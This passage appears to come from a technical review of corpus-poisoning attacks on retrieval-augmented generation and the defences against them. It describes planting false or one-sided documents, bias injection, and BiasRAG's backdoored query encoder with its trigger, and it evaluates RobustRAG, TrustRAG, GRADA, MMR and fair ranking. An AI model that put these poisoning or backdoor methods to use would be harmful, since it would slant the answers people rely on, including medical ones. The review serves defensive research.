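Xiang and colleagues tested their defence on Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B with ten passages from Google Search, one of them planted. On two sets of short-answer questions, the defence cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from between 37% and 80% to between 3% and 15%. They could certify 26% to 38% of the short answers and about 70% of the multiple-choice ones.

Estimates of how much RobustRAG slows a system and reduces its accuracy vary widely. Xiang and colleagues report that it took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG with Mistral 7B, and that accuracy on short-answer questions fell by at most seven points when nobody had planted false documents. Zhou and colleagues found that it took 11 to 12 times as long with Llama 3.1 8B, and that accuracy on clean documents fell from 76% to 45% with GPT-4o on Natural Questions. They were promoting a rival defence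 and may not have tuned RobustRAG as carefully as its designers did, but RobustRAG needs extra model calls however it is tuned.

As a defence, Wu and colleagues had a model judge each passage separately and took a majority vote, but this often made ADMIT more successful, particularly on scientific claims. Genuine passages that don't settle a claim probably produced no usable verdict, in which case a few confidently worded false ones could win the vote.

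### TrustRAG

RobustRAG works only when useful genuine passages outnumber planted ones. Zhou and colleagues designed TrustRAG for cases where they don't. Its first stage looks for near-copies, because an attacker who generates several texts for one question tends to produce very similar ones. The system sorts the retrieved documents into two clusters by their embeddings and removes a cluster if its embeddings are suspiciously close together. A check on shared wording stops it from discarding genuine documents clustered with a single planted one.

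In the second stage, the model writes down what it learned in training about the question. It compares this with the remaining documents, groups the information that agrees, and discards whatever conflicts or seems irrelevant. It then answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable, its training or the documents.

Zhou and colleagues increased the proportion of planted documents in steps. These are the success rates of PoisonedRAG against Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions:

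| Poisoning rate | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 2% |

TrustRAG takes about twice as long as ordinary RAG, but in this test it was more accurate on clean documents (82%, compared with 71%).

In the last row, TrustRAG's answers were still 83% accurate at a poisoning rate of 100%, when the retrieved documents should have contained little or no genuine evidence. Most of those correct answers presumably came from what the model had learned in training. Llama 3.1 8B can answer well-known trivia that way, but not questions about a side effect that doctors first reported last month.

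### GRADA

GRADA, a defence from Zheng and colleagues, needs no extra model calls. It retrieves ten documents instead of five and treats them as a network, with stronger links between more similar documents. An attacker writes a planted document to resemble the question, so it often has less in common with the genuine documents. In one comparison, the average similarity was 0.82 among genuine documents and 0.35 between planted and genuine ones.

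GRADA then scores the documents in much the same way as PageRank scores web pages:

$$s_i=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{j}\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_k w_{jk}}\,s_j$$

Here s_i is the score of document i, N is the number of documents, w_ij is the strength of the link between documents i and j, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A document gets a high score if it resembles other documents with high scores. The system repeats the calculation until the scores settle, then passes on the top five documents. The most effective version also weakens the links of documents that closely match the question.

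With one planted document and GPT-3.5-Turbo, this version cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 55.7% to 3.0% on Natural Questions, from 46.5% to 8.5% on MS MARCO and from 59.0% to 10.0% on HotpotQA. It added about 0.05 seconds per question. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on planted documents being a minority and becomes less effective when they aren't.

### Four agreeing documents and one correct dissenter

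All three defences rely at some point on agreement, either among the documents or with information already stored in the model. This is sensible when the document that disagrees was planted, but it can also count against a genuine document that is correct. Suppose the doctor asks for a drug's most serious side effect and the system retrieves five genuine documents. Four are trial reports that name nausea. The fifth is a case report that correctly names liver failure, which the trials were too small to detect.

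A majority vote selects nausea, four to one. Even if two more reports of liver failure were added to the list, nausea would still win, four to three.

The certificate guarantees that a certain number of added passages cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. A vote protected against any single planted passage therefore cannot be changed by a single correct passage either. Xiang and colleagues deliberately disregard clues such as rank and date because attackers can manipulate them, but without any such clues the system cannot tell a lone true report from a lone false one.

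RobustRAG's keyword version filters less strictly in this example. With five answers, the threshold is one, so it keeps "liver failure". The model then receives an alphabetical list containing "liver failure" and "nausea", with no indication that four documents named nausea and only one named liver failure. With ten answers, nine for nausea and one for liver failure, the threshold rises to two and "liver failure" is removed.

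TrustRAG's first stage would probably spare the case report, since it removes tight groups of documents, not isolated ones. It might even remove the four trial reports if they were rewordings of one press release. The case report is more at risk in the second stage. Zhou and colleagues describe the model's internal knowledge as reflecting the consensus of its training data, and a rare side effect is unlikely to be part of that consensus. If the model's knowledge includes only nausea as a side effect, the case report conflicts with both that knowledge and the other documents.

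Under GRADA, the case report's score depends on how closely it resembles the four trial reports. If the trial reports' links to one another have a strength of 0.82 and their links to the case report have a strength of 0.35, each trial report scores about 0.22 and the case report 0.12. A genuine report on the same drug would probably resemble the trials more than a planted text does. But even with links of 0.70, it would still come last, scoring 0.18 against 0.20 for each trial report. The system would drop it whenever there were at least five more closely linked documents to choose from.

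Documents with similar wording can still disagree, however. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factual Yet One-Sided* that grouping documents by meaning doesn't group them by stance, so defences like GRADA can miss planted documents that are true but one-sided. The same weakness would protect genuine dissenting reports that describe the same patients and tests as the majority but reach a different conclusion.

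A defence that looks for contradictions directly would offer no such protection. The survey *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2024) describes one such defence, ReliabilityRAG, which maps the contradictions among documents and looks for the largest set of documents that don't contradict each other. In the doctor's case, that set is the four trial reports.

### Signs of the loss in clean collections

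The claim that these defences lose a correct lone document is an inference from how they work. Published accuracy figures for clean collections are only indirect evidence, because they don't separate questions answered by many retrieved documents from those answered by only one. Natural Questions and MS MARCO also consist largely of questions with well-known answers, where favouring agreement should do little harm.

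HotpotQA is more revealing because its questions can require documents that have little in common. Zheng and colleagues tested the most effective version of GRADA on it with no planted text. Accuracy fell from 64.3% to 50.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 56.7% to 43.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. On the other two datasets, accuracy stayed about the same or rose. GRADA may have discarded necessary documents because they didn't resemble the rest, and it would discard the case report for the same reason.

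Zheng and colleagues also tested RobustRAG's keyword method on clean documents. Llama 3.1 8B lost 11 to 23 points across the three datasets. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 11 points on Natural Questions and 17 on MS MARCO, but gained 4 on HotpotQA. They suggest that the keyword step throws away useful information. Some of that information may have come from a single document, but the figures don't measure how much.

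A more direct test would use questions where one retrieved document is correct and the others are wrong, and count how often each defence keeps the correct one. Medical findings that later research confirmed would be suitable, provided the model had not learned the outcome in training.

Wu and colleagues recommend defences that track where a document came from. A system could then keep a lone report from a hospital's safety register and drop an anonymous web page, even though each contradicts the other retrieved documents. But the system would need a rule for which sources to trust, and that rule might exclude a patient's own report.

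## Attack experiments with true but one-sided documents

Anyone can expose an invented trial by looking for it, but that check doesn't catch accurate articles about real trials. Suppose the drug's manufacturer pays for seven such articles, all about trials that found no liver damage. If these articles push the three harm reports out of the top five, every sentence in the system's answer to the doctor can be true while the answer omits the evidence of harm, which she most needs to know about.

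Wu and Saxena (2025) named this kind of corpus poisoning "bias injection" in *Bias Injection Attacks on RAG Databases and Sanitization Defenses*. The current version of their paper uses the term "epistemic bias injection".

### Why true documents can mislead

A fact-checker compares claims one at a time with reliable sources, so the manufacturer's articles would pass because nothing in them is false. Common measures of RAG quality can also miss one-sidedness. Yang and colleagues point out that an answer can score well on faithfulness and relevance when it faithfully restates a one-sided set of documents.

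How much a true document should change a reader's mind depends on how the document reached her. In the doctor's original collection, 17 of the 20 documents report no liver damage. Suppose that 17 would do so if the drug were harmful, and all 20 would if it were safe. Five documents drawn at random would then all report no damage 40% of the time for a harmful drug and every time for a safe one. Five such randomly drawn documents should therefore multiply the doctor's odds that the drug is safe by 1/0.40, or 2.5.

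If somebody chose the five documents because they were reassuring, she would have seen five reassuring documents whatever the truth was, so they should not change her odds at all. An unbiased selection could have produced the same five documents, so she can't tell from their contents how they were chosen.

### Selected facts and edited documents

*BadRAG* (2024) contains an early version of the idea, under the name "Selective-Fact as an Attack". Most of the paper is about a retrieval backdoor, in which planted passages rank highly only when a question contains a particular trigger. In the selective-fact version, these passages present real facts that favour one impression of the subject. In tests with models including GPT-4, the rate of negative responses to the targeted questions rose from 0.22% to 72%. The attacker had tuned the passages to the trigger, so the result is stronger evidence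 of how a generator responds to one-sided facts than of how easily such facts get retrieved.

Later attacks targeted opinions on controversial subjects. *FlippedRAG* (2025) showed that an attacker who can't inspect a retriever can build an imitation of it from the documents it returns and use the imitation to raise a planted document's rank.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) expanded the target from single questions to whole topics in *Topic-FlipRAG*. A user might ask about the battery life of wearable devices and then about the accuracy of their health tracking, and the attack tries to shift the answers to all such questions towards the attacker's position. The attacker edits an existing document to cover more of what people ask about the topic while still supporting that position, then adds a short phrase to raise the document's rank further.

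The method limits how much the document's wording and meaning can change, but these limits don't require the added sentences to be true. So "true but one-sided" describes this attack only loosely.

Wu and Saxena slightly overstate their objection that the attacker needs permission to edit the database. Gong and colleagues give the example of Wikipedia, where an attacker can change an article before a RAG system copies it. But other editors may undo the change, and most websites don't let strangers edit their pages, so publishing something new is usually easier.

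The attack produced an average stance variation of 0.5 on the paper's own scale across four subject areas, and clearly outperformed earlier attacks. Filtering out unusual wording, masking random words and reranking all failed to stop it.

Gong and colleagues also tested the effect on people, and found that participants' positions on controversial topics had shifted by more than 16% after they used a poisoned system. Most attack experiments measure only the model's answer, so this is valuable evidence that a one-sided answer can also influence its reader. It doesn't establish how long the change lasts, and people who have just read a one-sided answer may report an opinion they would not hold a week later.

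*DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack from a single topic to coordinated influence over a wider set of questions.

### A score for stance

Wu and Saxena wanted an attack that needs neither existing documents nor knowledge of the subject, so they had to measure stance automatically. They used the geometry of embeddings to do this.

They start with several "anchor" passages that take different positions on the same question. Each passage's embedding is a point in space, and together the points form a cloud. A standard technique called principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest. Since the passages share a subject and differ mainly in viewpoint, this direction should run from one side of the debate to the other. The polarization score (PS) of any passage is its position along that direction:

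$$u=\arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\operatorname{Var}_j\big(v\cdot E(a_j)\big),\qquad PS(d)=u\cdot E(d)$$

Here a_j is the j-th anchor passage, E gives a passage's embedding, and u is the polarization axis, which has length 1. In two dimensions, if u is (0.6, 0.8), a passage with embedding (0, 1) scores 0.8 and a passage with embedding (1, 0) scores 0.6.

The calculation needs no stance labels, but it doesn't determine which end of the axis means "for" and which means "against". Somebody has to read a passage to find out. An attacker who wants to tilt the answer but doesn't care which way can use either end.

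To validate the score, Wu and Saxena had GPT-5.2 rate 350 passages on 50 questions, using a seven-point scale from strongly opposing to strongly supporting. The average rank correlation between the score and the ratings was 0.91, where 1 would mean that they put the passages in exactly the same order. Because the ratings came from a model, Wu and Saxena rely on an earlier check of model ratings by Gong and colleagues for evidence that people would agree.

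The score also depends on stance being the largest difference among the anchor passages. If half the passages about a drug covered children and the other half adults, the axis might separate them by age group instead of stance.

Wu and Saxena define epistemic bias as the change in the average score after an attack. They consider it an advantage that this definition requires no agreement on what a neutral answer would be, but it also counts corrections as bias. If a patient group published accurate accounts of the liver damage that trials had missed, the resulting shift in answers would count as bias, just like the shift caused by the manufacturer's campaign. In their account, the two cases differ because an attacker acts covertly and without authorisation, which cannot be determined from an embedding.

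### As many planted passages as real ones

For their main test, Wu and Saxena used WIKI-BALANCE, a set of 452 controversial questions with 4,662 relevant Wikipedia pages, or about ten per question. For each question they planted one, five or ten machine-written passages, all leaning the same way, then repeated the test with passages leaning the other way. The retriever was a small model trained on MS MARCO, and it passed five documents to Llama 3 8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B or GPT-4.1.

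Without an attack, the retriever's recall of relevant pages was 0.64. The attack removed between 15% and 98% of the relevant pages from the results, depending on how many planted passages were in the collection. The 15% figure presumably comes from planting a single passage, which can take only one of the five places in the results. At 98%, recall would be only about 0.01, and almost all the text given to the generator would be planted.

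The format of the documents probably explains part of this displacement. Retrievers tend to rank short, direct text higher, and the planted documents were articles written to answer the question, while the genuine ones were whole Wikipedia pages, many over 10,000 tokens long. Xion and Nejdl's results suggest that training on MS MARCO may also have made the retriever rank machine-written text higher. The attack might work less well on a collection of short passages.

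The answers of all three generators shifted in the attacker's direction, and shifted further as the number of planted passages grew. The shifts were similar in size, so GPT-4.1 was not clearly more resistant than an 8-billion-parameter model.

The generators were instructed to think critically about the passages, which should have helped them resist the bias. But they were also told to reach their own conclusions instead of summarising the passages, which may have made them easier to sway than if they had laid out both sides. The measurement is somewhat circular, because the attacker chooses passages with extreme polarization scores and the experiment measures success with the same score. Without the GPT-5.2 ratings, it would be hard to know whether the answers had changed in stance or only in some other feature of their embeddings.

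### What the fact-checker found

Wu and Saxena then ran both kinds of passage through WikiCheck, an automated tool that compares individual sentences with Wikipedia.

| Passages | Sentences the tool could not judge | Judged sentences that it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 71% | 63% |
| Planted, positive direction | 69% | 73% |
| Planted, negative direction | 68% | 79% |

The planted passages did slightly better than the genuine ones, so using this tool as a filter would remove more genuine text than planted text.

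This result doesn't show that the planted passages were true. The tool could check only about three in ten of their sentences and rated 21% to 27% of those as contradicted, so it supported only about a quarter of all the planted sentences. It also rated as contradicted 37% of the sentences it could check in genuine Wikipedia pages, although it uses Wikipedia as its reference. Wu and Saxena acknowledge that the tool is imperfect and that some sentences look false only when taken out of context. The test therefore shows that one automated checker can't separate planted passages from genuine ones. A better checker might find errors in some of the planted passages.

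Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence on this point. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents planted in their experiment. After a review of the doubtful cases, they judged that the sources supported every claim they could verify and that all 252 documents were clearly one-sided. But the sources were themselves arguments from one side of a debate, so this check mainly confirms that the documents reported those arguments accurately.

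### Smaller doses

In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang and colleagues tested much smaller shares of planted passages than ten out of twenty. They wrote 210 questions, five on each of 42 public controversies, such as whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription. The document collection contained arguments from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of such debates, along with neutral Wikipedia texts and about 52,000 documents on other subjects.

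They planted two, four, five or seven documents per topic, all on the same side. Adding seven to a topic with 30 existing ProCon documents gives a poisoning share of 7/37, or 18.9%, which was also the average share when seven were planted. This share excludes neutral texts, which averaged ten per topic. Including ten neutral texts in the example would lower it to 7/47, about 15%. The planted documents made up less than 0.6% of the whole collection.

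GPT-5-mini then classified each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1), and the stance score is the average:

$$s=\frac{1}{|Q'|}\sum_{q\in Q'}v(a_q)$$

Q′ is the set of questions with a usable answer, excluding refusals and blocked answers, a_q is the answer to question q, and v is that answer's value. A score of 0 can mean that every answer was balanced, or that half took one side and half took the other, so the score may miss one-sidedness in individual answers.

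With BGE-large as the retriever, k = 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as the generator, the scores were:

| Planted per topic | Average poisoning share | Supporting documents planted | Opposing documents planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

The effect grew with every increase in the dose, in both directions. Yang and colleagues compare these scores with 0, but the clean collection already scored +0.043. Relative to that baseline, the largest dose moved the score by 0.33 in one direction and 0.37 in the other. A shift of 0.33 would result if a third of the answers changed from neutral to supporting, or if a sixth changed from opposing to supporting.

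The evidence is weaker at the smallest dose, two supporting documents per topic. The 95% confidence interval runs from +0.014 to +0.215, which excludes 0 but includes the clean score of +0.043, so the documents may have had little effect.

At the largest dose, the generator received on average 1.7 planted documents out of five in the supporting direction and 1.4 in the opposing direction. A random draw from the ProCon documents would have included about 0.9. Most of the documents the generator received were therefore still genuine, unlike in the heaviest attacks by Wu and Saxena.

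Fewer than two planted documents can matter. Suppose the top five would normally contain two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one. If 1.7 planted supporting documents displace the others in proportion, the generator receives about three supporting documents and 1.3 opposing ones, a ratio of more than two to one instead of an even split.

The instructions probably strengthened the effect. They required the generator to answer directly in three to five sentences, use only the retrieved documents and not mention that the evidence was limited. In ordinary use, a model might add the missing side from its training.

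GPT-5-mini's judgements are another possible source of error. They matched reference labels for 45 of 50 answers, but a model proposed those labels before a researcher reviewed them, and all 50 answers came from clean collections. Still, random mistakes by the judge seem unlikely to produce a steady rise in one direction and a steady fall in the other.

The experiment also starts from an unusually even debate, with 738 supporting and 740 opposing documents. If a collection had 15 documents on each side and an attacker added seven to one side, a random draw of five would miss the other side entirely only 6% of the time, compared with 53% for the harm reports in the doctor's collection. Yang and colleagues therefore measured how planted documents tilt a balanced debate. The same number of planted documents could do more damage to minority evidence, but they did not test this.

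### Comparing the generators

Yang and colleagues repeated the largest dose with four more generators, using the same retrieved documents. The last column below is half the distance between the two scores. It estimates how far the attack moved each model and largely cancels out any tendency the model has to favour supporting or opposing answers.

| Generator | Supporting documents planted | Opposing documents planted | Half the distance |
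|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.40 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.39 |
| Llama-4-Maverick-17B | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.21 |

Four of the five models moved by similar amounts, and Gemma moved by roughly half as much. Most of the difference comes from the opposing documents, which moved Gemma's score only slightly below zero. Refusals don't explain this, because only nine of Gemma's 210 answers were missing from that test, and counting all nine as opposing would lower its score only to about −0.13.

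Gemma may lean towards supporting answers, or it may write more neutral ones whatever it reads. A run on the clean collection would help to show which, but Yang and colleagues report one only for Claude Opus 4.8. Llama's high score of +0.495 likewise doesn't prove that it is the most easily swayed, since its answers may have leaned that way before the attack.

### Attacks that amplify stereotypes

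Some attacks target a group of people instead of one side of a debate. Wu and Saxena describe BRRA, an attack that directly alters the embeddings of passages to introduce discriminatory bias, such as gender or racial bias. Turning an altered embedding back into text can introduce factual errors, so these passages may be easier to detect than accurate ones. Wu and Saxena also tested a reranking method, also called BRRA, as a defence.

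BiasRAG requires a much more powerful attacker. In *Your RAG is Unfair*, Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) assume that the victim has downloaded a query encoder that the attacker has tampered with. When a question about the target group contains a hidden trigger, this encoder moves the question's embedding towards stereotypes about the group. The attacker also plants documents that express those stereotypes. Bias injection instead uses documents that are true but one-sided, so the two attacks are alike mainly in trying to stay hidden.

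The tests used DPR as the retriever and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the main generator. The success rate is the increase, compared with a clean system, in how often an answer contains a word from a list of biased terms. An answer that mentioned a stereotype to reject it could therefore count as a success.

| Questions | Text generation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Target group, with the trigger | 90.1% | 75.1% |
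| Other groups, with the trigger | 6.9% | 12.7% |
| Target group, without the trigger | 22.0% | 15.2% |

Bagwe and colleagues also tested the attack with each half removed. When they kept the planted documents but used an untampered encoder, the attack's success rate in text generation fell from 90.1% to 59.2% on questions containing the trigger, but rose from 22.0% to 49.3% on questions without it. The tampered encoder therefore made the attack stronger, and also harder to notice because it confined most of the bias to questions containing the trigger. Using an encoder from a trusted source removes that advantage, but the planted documents can still do considerable harm.

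In further tests with GPT-2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, the success rate ranged from 64% to 85%. These models are old, and newer ones may be less likely to repeat stereotypes.

### Open questions and narrow ones

Bias injection needs true material that favours one side, and some questions offer more of it than others. Wu and Saxena compared WIKI-BALANCE with two other sets of questions. One came from HotpotQA, whose factual questions they had a model rewrite to be more open-ended. The other came from discussions on Reddit. They checked how many planted passages both outranked the genuine ones and leaned clearly in the intended direction:

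| Question set | Outranked genuine passages and leaned as intended | Outranked them but did not lean enough |
|---|---|---|
| WIKI-BALANCE | 86.0% to 87.5% | 1.7% to 2.4% |
| HotpotQA, rewritten | 71.8% to 75.8% | 20.2% to 24.0% |
| Reddit discussions | 43.9% to 50.2% | 29.4% to 36.9% |

On the narrower questions, more passages ranked highly but had little slant, and the generators' answers shifted less. Wu and Saxena conclude that the attack is inherently limited where the facts strongly favour one view, because it is hard to write something accurate that supports the other.

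That limit may be less protective than it sounds. Most well-established findings have a few true facts that seem to count against them, such as the isolated report of an adverse reaction in Wu and Saxena's HPV vaccine example.

A large literature offers some protection against this attack, as it does against flooding with false articles. A topic in these experiments had about ten genuine pages or 35 genuine arguments. With 3,000 genuine documents, an attacker would need to plant around 700 to reach a share of 18.9%, and a search engine would be more likely to detect that many similar articles.

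Language models wrote the planted documents in both experiments, which made them more uniform than those in a real campaign might be. Yang and colleagues' planted documents were all between 45 and 82 words long, while the ProCon texts were up to 361. Lobbyists and activists write in many formats and styles, and some publish in places that readers trust and search engines rank highly. Their documents might match a question's wording less closely, but would be harder to recognise as a group.

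The doctor's question has a factual answer, but there are true reports on both sides. Someone could use the 17 reports that would reassure her or the three that would alarm her, and in either case could have a model reword them in enough ways to fill the top five.

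## Tests of diversity reranking and fair exposure

A few true reports can fill the top five only if the retriever accepts several rewordings of each. Diversity reranking makes this harder by reordering the candidate documents so that those selected differ in content. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) proposed the best-known method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. MMR long predates RAG and aims to reduce repetition in search results and summaries while keeping them relevant. Fair exposure instead rotates equally relevant documents through the top five when people repeat a query.

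### How MMR selects documents

MMR builds its list one document at a time. At each step, it selects the candidate d with the highest score:

$$\text{MMR}(d)=\lambda\,\mathrm{Sim}(d,q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{s\in S}\mathrm{Sim}(d,s)$$

Sim is the similarity between two embeddings, q is the query and S is the set of documents already selected. The weight λ sets the balance between relevance and novelty, and a value of 1 ranks documents by relevance alone.

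Suppose λ is 0.5 and MMR has already selected document A, which reports no liver damage. Three candidates remain:

| Candidate | Similarity to the query | Similarity to A | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.44 − 0.475 = −0.035 |
| C | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.43 − 0.30 = 0.13 |
| D | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.39 − 0.35 = 0.04 |

MMR therefore ranks C second. An ordinary ranking would have put B there, but B is nearly a copy of A, so the doctor loses little by not seeing it. Now suppose that B and C, like A, report no liver damage and only D reports some. The top two results then differ in wording but take the same stance. Changing λ would not have put D second, because C is both more relevant than D and less similar to A.

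D can disagree with A and still resemble it more than C does. For example, A and D might both describe liver tests in adults on the same dose, while C describes children.

D would take third place unless its similarity to C was above 0.85. In a real search, though, D would have more competition, because the doctor's collection has 17 reassuring reports and any that covered a new dose or group of patients could score well. MMR therefore works well against near-copies, but it helps a dissenting report only if that report also differs from the others in content.

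### SMART and noisy queries

*SMART-RAG* (2024) describes SMART, which scores passages as a set using a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets whose members differ. For two equally relevant passages with similarity s, the weight on choosing both is proportional to 1 − s². This value is 0.64 for A and C but about 0.10 for A and B.

SMART also checks passages for contradictions and aims to select a set that has none. *SMART-RAG* reports good results on fact verification and on questions that require several documents. In the doctor's case, however, the report of liver damage is the passage most likely to contradict the others, so the check could remove the evidence she needs.

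The third method, BRRA, is the retrieval half of the defence that Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification in RAG*, proposed against their attack of the same name. It adds random noise to the query's embedding several times, searches with each version, and scores each document d:

$$S(d)=\omega_1 f(d)+\frac{\omega_2}{r(d)}$$

Here f(d) is the share of searches that returned the document, r(d) is its average rank in those searches, and ω₁ and ω₂ are weights. Wang and colleagues reason that a document tuned to one exact query should drop out when the query changes slightly. But a planted passage that is about the doctor's question should keep appearing, while a harm report that barely made the original list might drop out.

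### Results under bias injection

Wu and Saxena tested all three methods against their own attack, with one, five or ten planted passages per question. Each method chose five passages from the retriever's top 20.

| Method | Relevant pages lost | Planted passages per relevant page, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15% to 98% | 98 |
| BRRA | 22% to 98% | 20 |
| SMART | 42% to 65% | 0.86 |
| MMR | 47% to 65% | 0.85 |

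MMR and SMART kept the planted passages from filling every place, but when five or ten were planted, they took more than 19% of the places under every method. At worst, the generator received nearly as many planted passages as relevant ones.

Much of MMR's loss of relevant pages seems to come from MMR itself. Wu and Saxena report that MMR and SMART kept more relevant pages as the number of planted passages rose, so MMR's 65% loss must come from the test with a single planted passage. With no defence, retrieval lost just 15% of the relevant pages in that test.

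The size of the pool may explain this odd pattern. Each question had about ten relevant pages, so a pool of 20 with one planted passage would contain about nine irrelevant pages. MMR would tend to select these because they differ from the relevant ones. Ten planted passages would push most of the irrelevant pages out of the pool.

The results for BRRA are hard to interpret. Wu and Saxena report that it admitted the fewest planted passages, but also that planted material often overwhelmed its results. They blame the noise added to the query, which they say barely changes its direction and leaves its similarity to the original above 0.9. But their noise vector was as long as the query's embedding, and in many dimensions a random vector is almost at right angles to the query. Adding it should turn the query by about 45 degrees and lower the similarity to about 0.71. They also left out the other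 half of the defence, which adds fairness instructions to the prompt.

The answers improved less than the lists of passages did. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as the generator, Wu and Saxena's figures imply that, compared with no defence, MMR reduced the average shift in the answers' stance by about 32%, SMART by 40% and BRRA by 5%.

### MMR compared with a stance quota

Yang and colleagues compared MMR, a random choice of five documents from the top 20, and a stance quota, which reserves places for documents on each side. They used their largest dose of planted documents, an average poisoning share of 18.9%, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the generator. As before, a positive stance score means the answers leaned towards the supporting side.

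| How the system chose five documents | Supporting side planted: planted documents received | Supporting side planted: stance score | Opposing side planted: planted documents received | Opposing side planted: stance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 1.743 | +0.373 | 1.424 | −0.325 |
| At random | 1.267 | +0.330 | 1.152 | −0.234 |
| MMR | 1.048 | +0.197 | 0.900 | −0.148 |
| Stance quota | 1.181 | +0.153 | 0.986 | +0.038 |

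MMR admitted the fewest planted documents in both directions and roughly halved the slant. The shift away from the clean collection's score of +0.043 fell from 0.33 to 0.15 in the supporting direction and from 0.37 to 0.19 in the opposing one.

When the planted documents opposed the proposal, the quota let in slightly more of them than MMR did (0.986 per question against 0.900). Even so, the quota brought the answers' score almost exactly back to the clean score, while MMR left it at −0.148. The difference between the two methods was 0.187 (95% confidence interval 0.071 to 0.311). When the planted documents supported the proposal, the difference was only 0.043 and the interval included zero, so neither method was clearly better.

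The number of planted documents therefore only partly indicates an answer's slant. MMR may drop a planted document because it resembles another, then replace it with a genuine document that makes a new argument for the same side. The quota can admit a planted document and still balance it with documents from the other side.

The comparison gave the quota an advantage because it could search as far as rank 50 for a missing stance, while MMR had only the top 20. Yang and colleagues ran MMR only at λ = 0.5. A lower value might have removed more planted documents, though MMR would still have ignored stance.

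### What diversity costs without an attack

Most queries involve no attacker, so a defence that makes ordinary results worse could do more harm than good. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* reports that MMR consistently lowered nDCG@10 in single-field collections. But *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes an earlier system, DiversityRAG, in which MMR and a similar method made answers more accurate.

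These results are compatible because they measure different things. nDCG@10 counts every relevant document in the top ten, even if they all contain the same fact, although one copy may be enough for a generator. An operator who chose λ to maximise nDCG@10 would tend to reduce diversity, because replacing the fourth reassuring report with something less similar to the query usually lowers the score. Neither result shows what happens to minority evidence, which would have to be tested on questions where only one or two documents disagree with the rest.

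### Giving equally relevant documents a turn

MMR, like an ordinary ranking, returns the same five documents every time someone asks the same question. The fair ranking that Kim and Diaz apply to RAG adds randomness so that documents of equal merit reach the generator equally often over many requests.

Their system draws documents one at a time. The probability that it draws document d next is

$$p(d)=\frac{\exp(s_d^{\,\alpha})}{\sum_{d'}\exp(s_{d'}^{\,\alpha})}$$

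where s_d is the retriever's score for the document, rescaled to lie between 1 and 2, and the sum covers the documents not yet drawn. The setting α is the one that Lunardi and colleagues also used for patient records.

Suppose one document scores 2 and another scores 1.9. When α is 1, the system is 1.1 times as likely to draw the higher-scoring document next as the other one. When α is 4, it is about 19 times as likely, and when α is 8, it practically always draws the higher-scoring document first. Small differences in score therefore have a large effect unless α is low. If the case report scores slightly lower only because it says "raised transaminases" instead of "liver damage", it will get less exposure than its relevance warrants.

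Kim and Diaz combined three retrievers (BM25, SPLADE and Contriever) with four generators (three sizes of Flan-T5, and Flan-UL2). They tested these 12 set-ups on seven personalisation tasks, in which a model uses a person's past documents to tailor its output to that person. For each query they sampled 100 rankings, gave the generator the top five documents from each, and compared the average quality of the answers with the quality achieved using a fixed ranking.

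The paper reports detailed results for two tasks, one a classification task based on academic papers and the other a writing task based on news articles. When the rankings were close to completely random, answer quality fell in all 24 combinations of set-up and task, and the fall was statistically significant in 21. At the less random levels, 96 comparisons produced ten significant gains and one significant loss, while chance alone would produce two or three of each. Nine of the ten gains came from the two largest generators.

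Moderate randomness evidently did these systems little harm and sometimes helped. Kim and Diaz suggest it may remove distracting documents that always rank highly, or bring in useful ones that the retriever missed.

The tasks were unusually easy, though. In the news task, 31% of the available documents were useful, a much higher share than in most searches, so even a random set of five would contain one or two on average. With patient records, Lunardi and colleagues found that even moderate randomness lowered accuracy.

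The definition of a useful document also limits what the experiment can show about minority evidence. Kim and Diaz counted a document as useful if adding it alone brought the model's output closer to a single reference answer. If the reference answer followed the majority, a correct dissenting report would count as useless.

A document that reaches the generator may still not influence the answer. As the rankings became fairer, the generators used a smaller share of the documents they received. Exposure generally became more equal among the documents they used, but not always by as much as in the rankings.

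Fair exposure offers only limited protection against planted documents, because it gives them a share of the places too. If the system treats the manufacturer's seven articles as no less relevant than the doctor's 20 documents, the articles will fill 26% of the places on average. That is much better than letting them fill the whole top five, but the manufacturer could still gain exposure by publishing more articles. The random choice tested by Yang and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, and it left most of the slant in place.

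### Equal exposure and unequal answers

Giving individual documents equal exposure does not give groups equal exposure, because a group with more documents gets more exposure in total. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) found that random ranking like Kim and Diaz's still gave protected demographic groups little exposure. A version that also adjusted for group representation treated groups most equally in the answers, but its answers were the least useful of any method tested.

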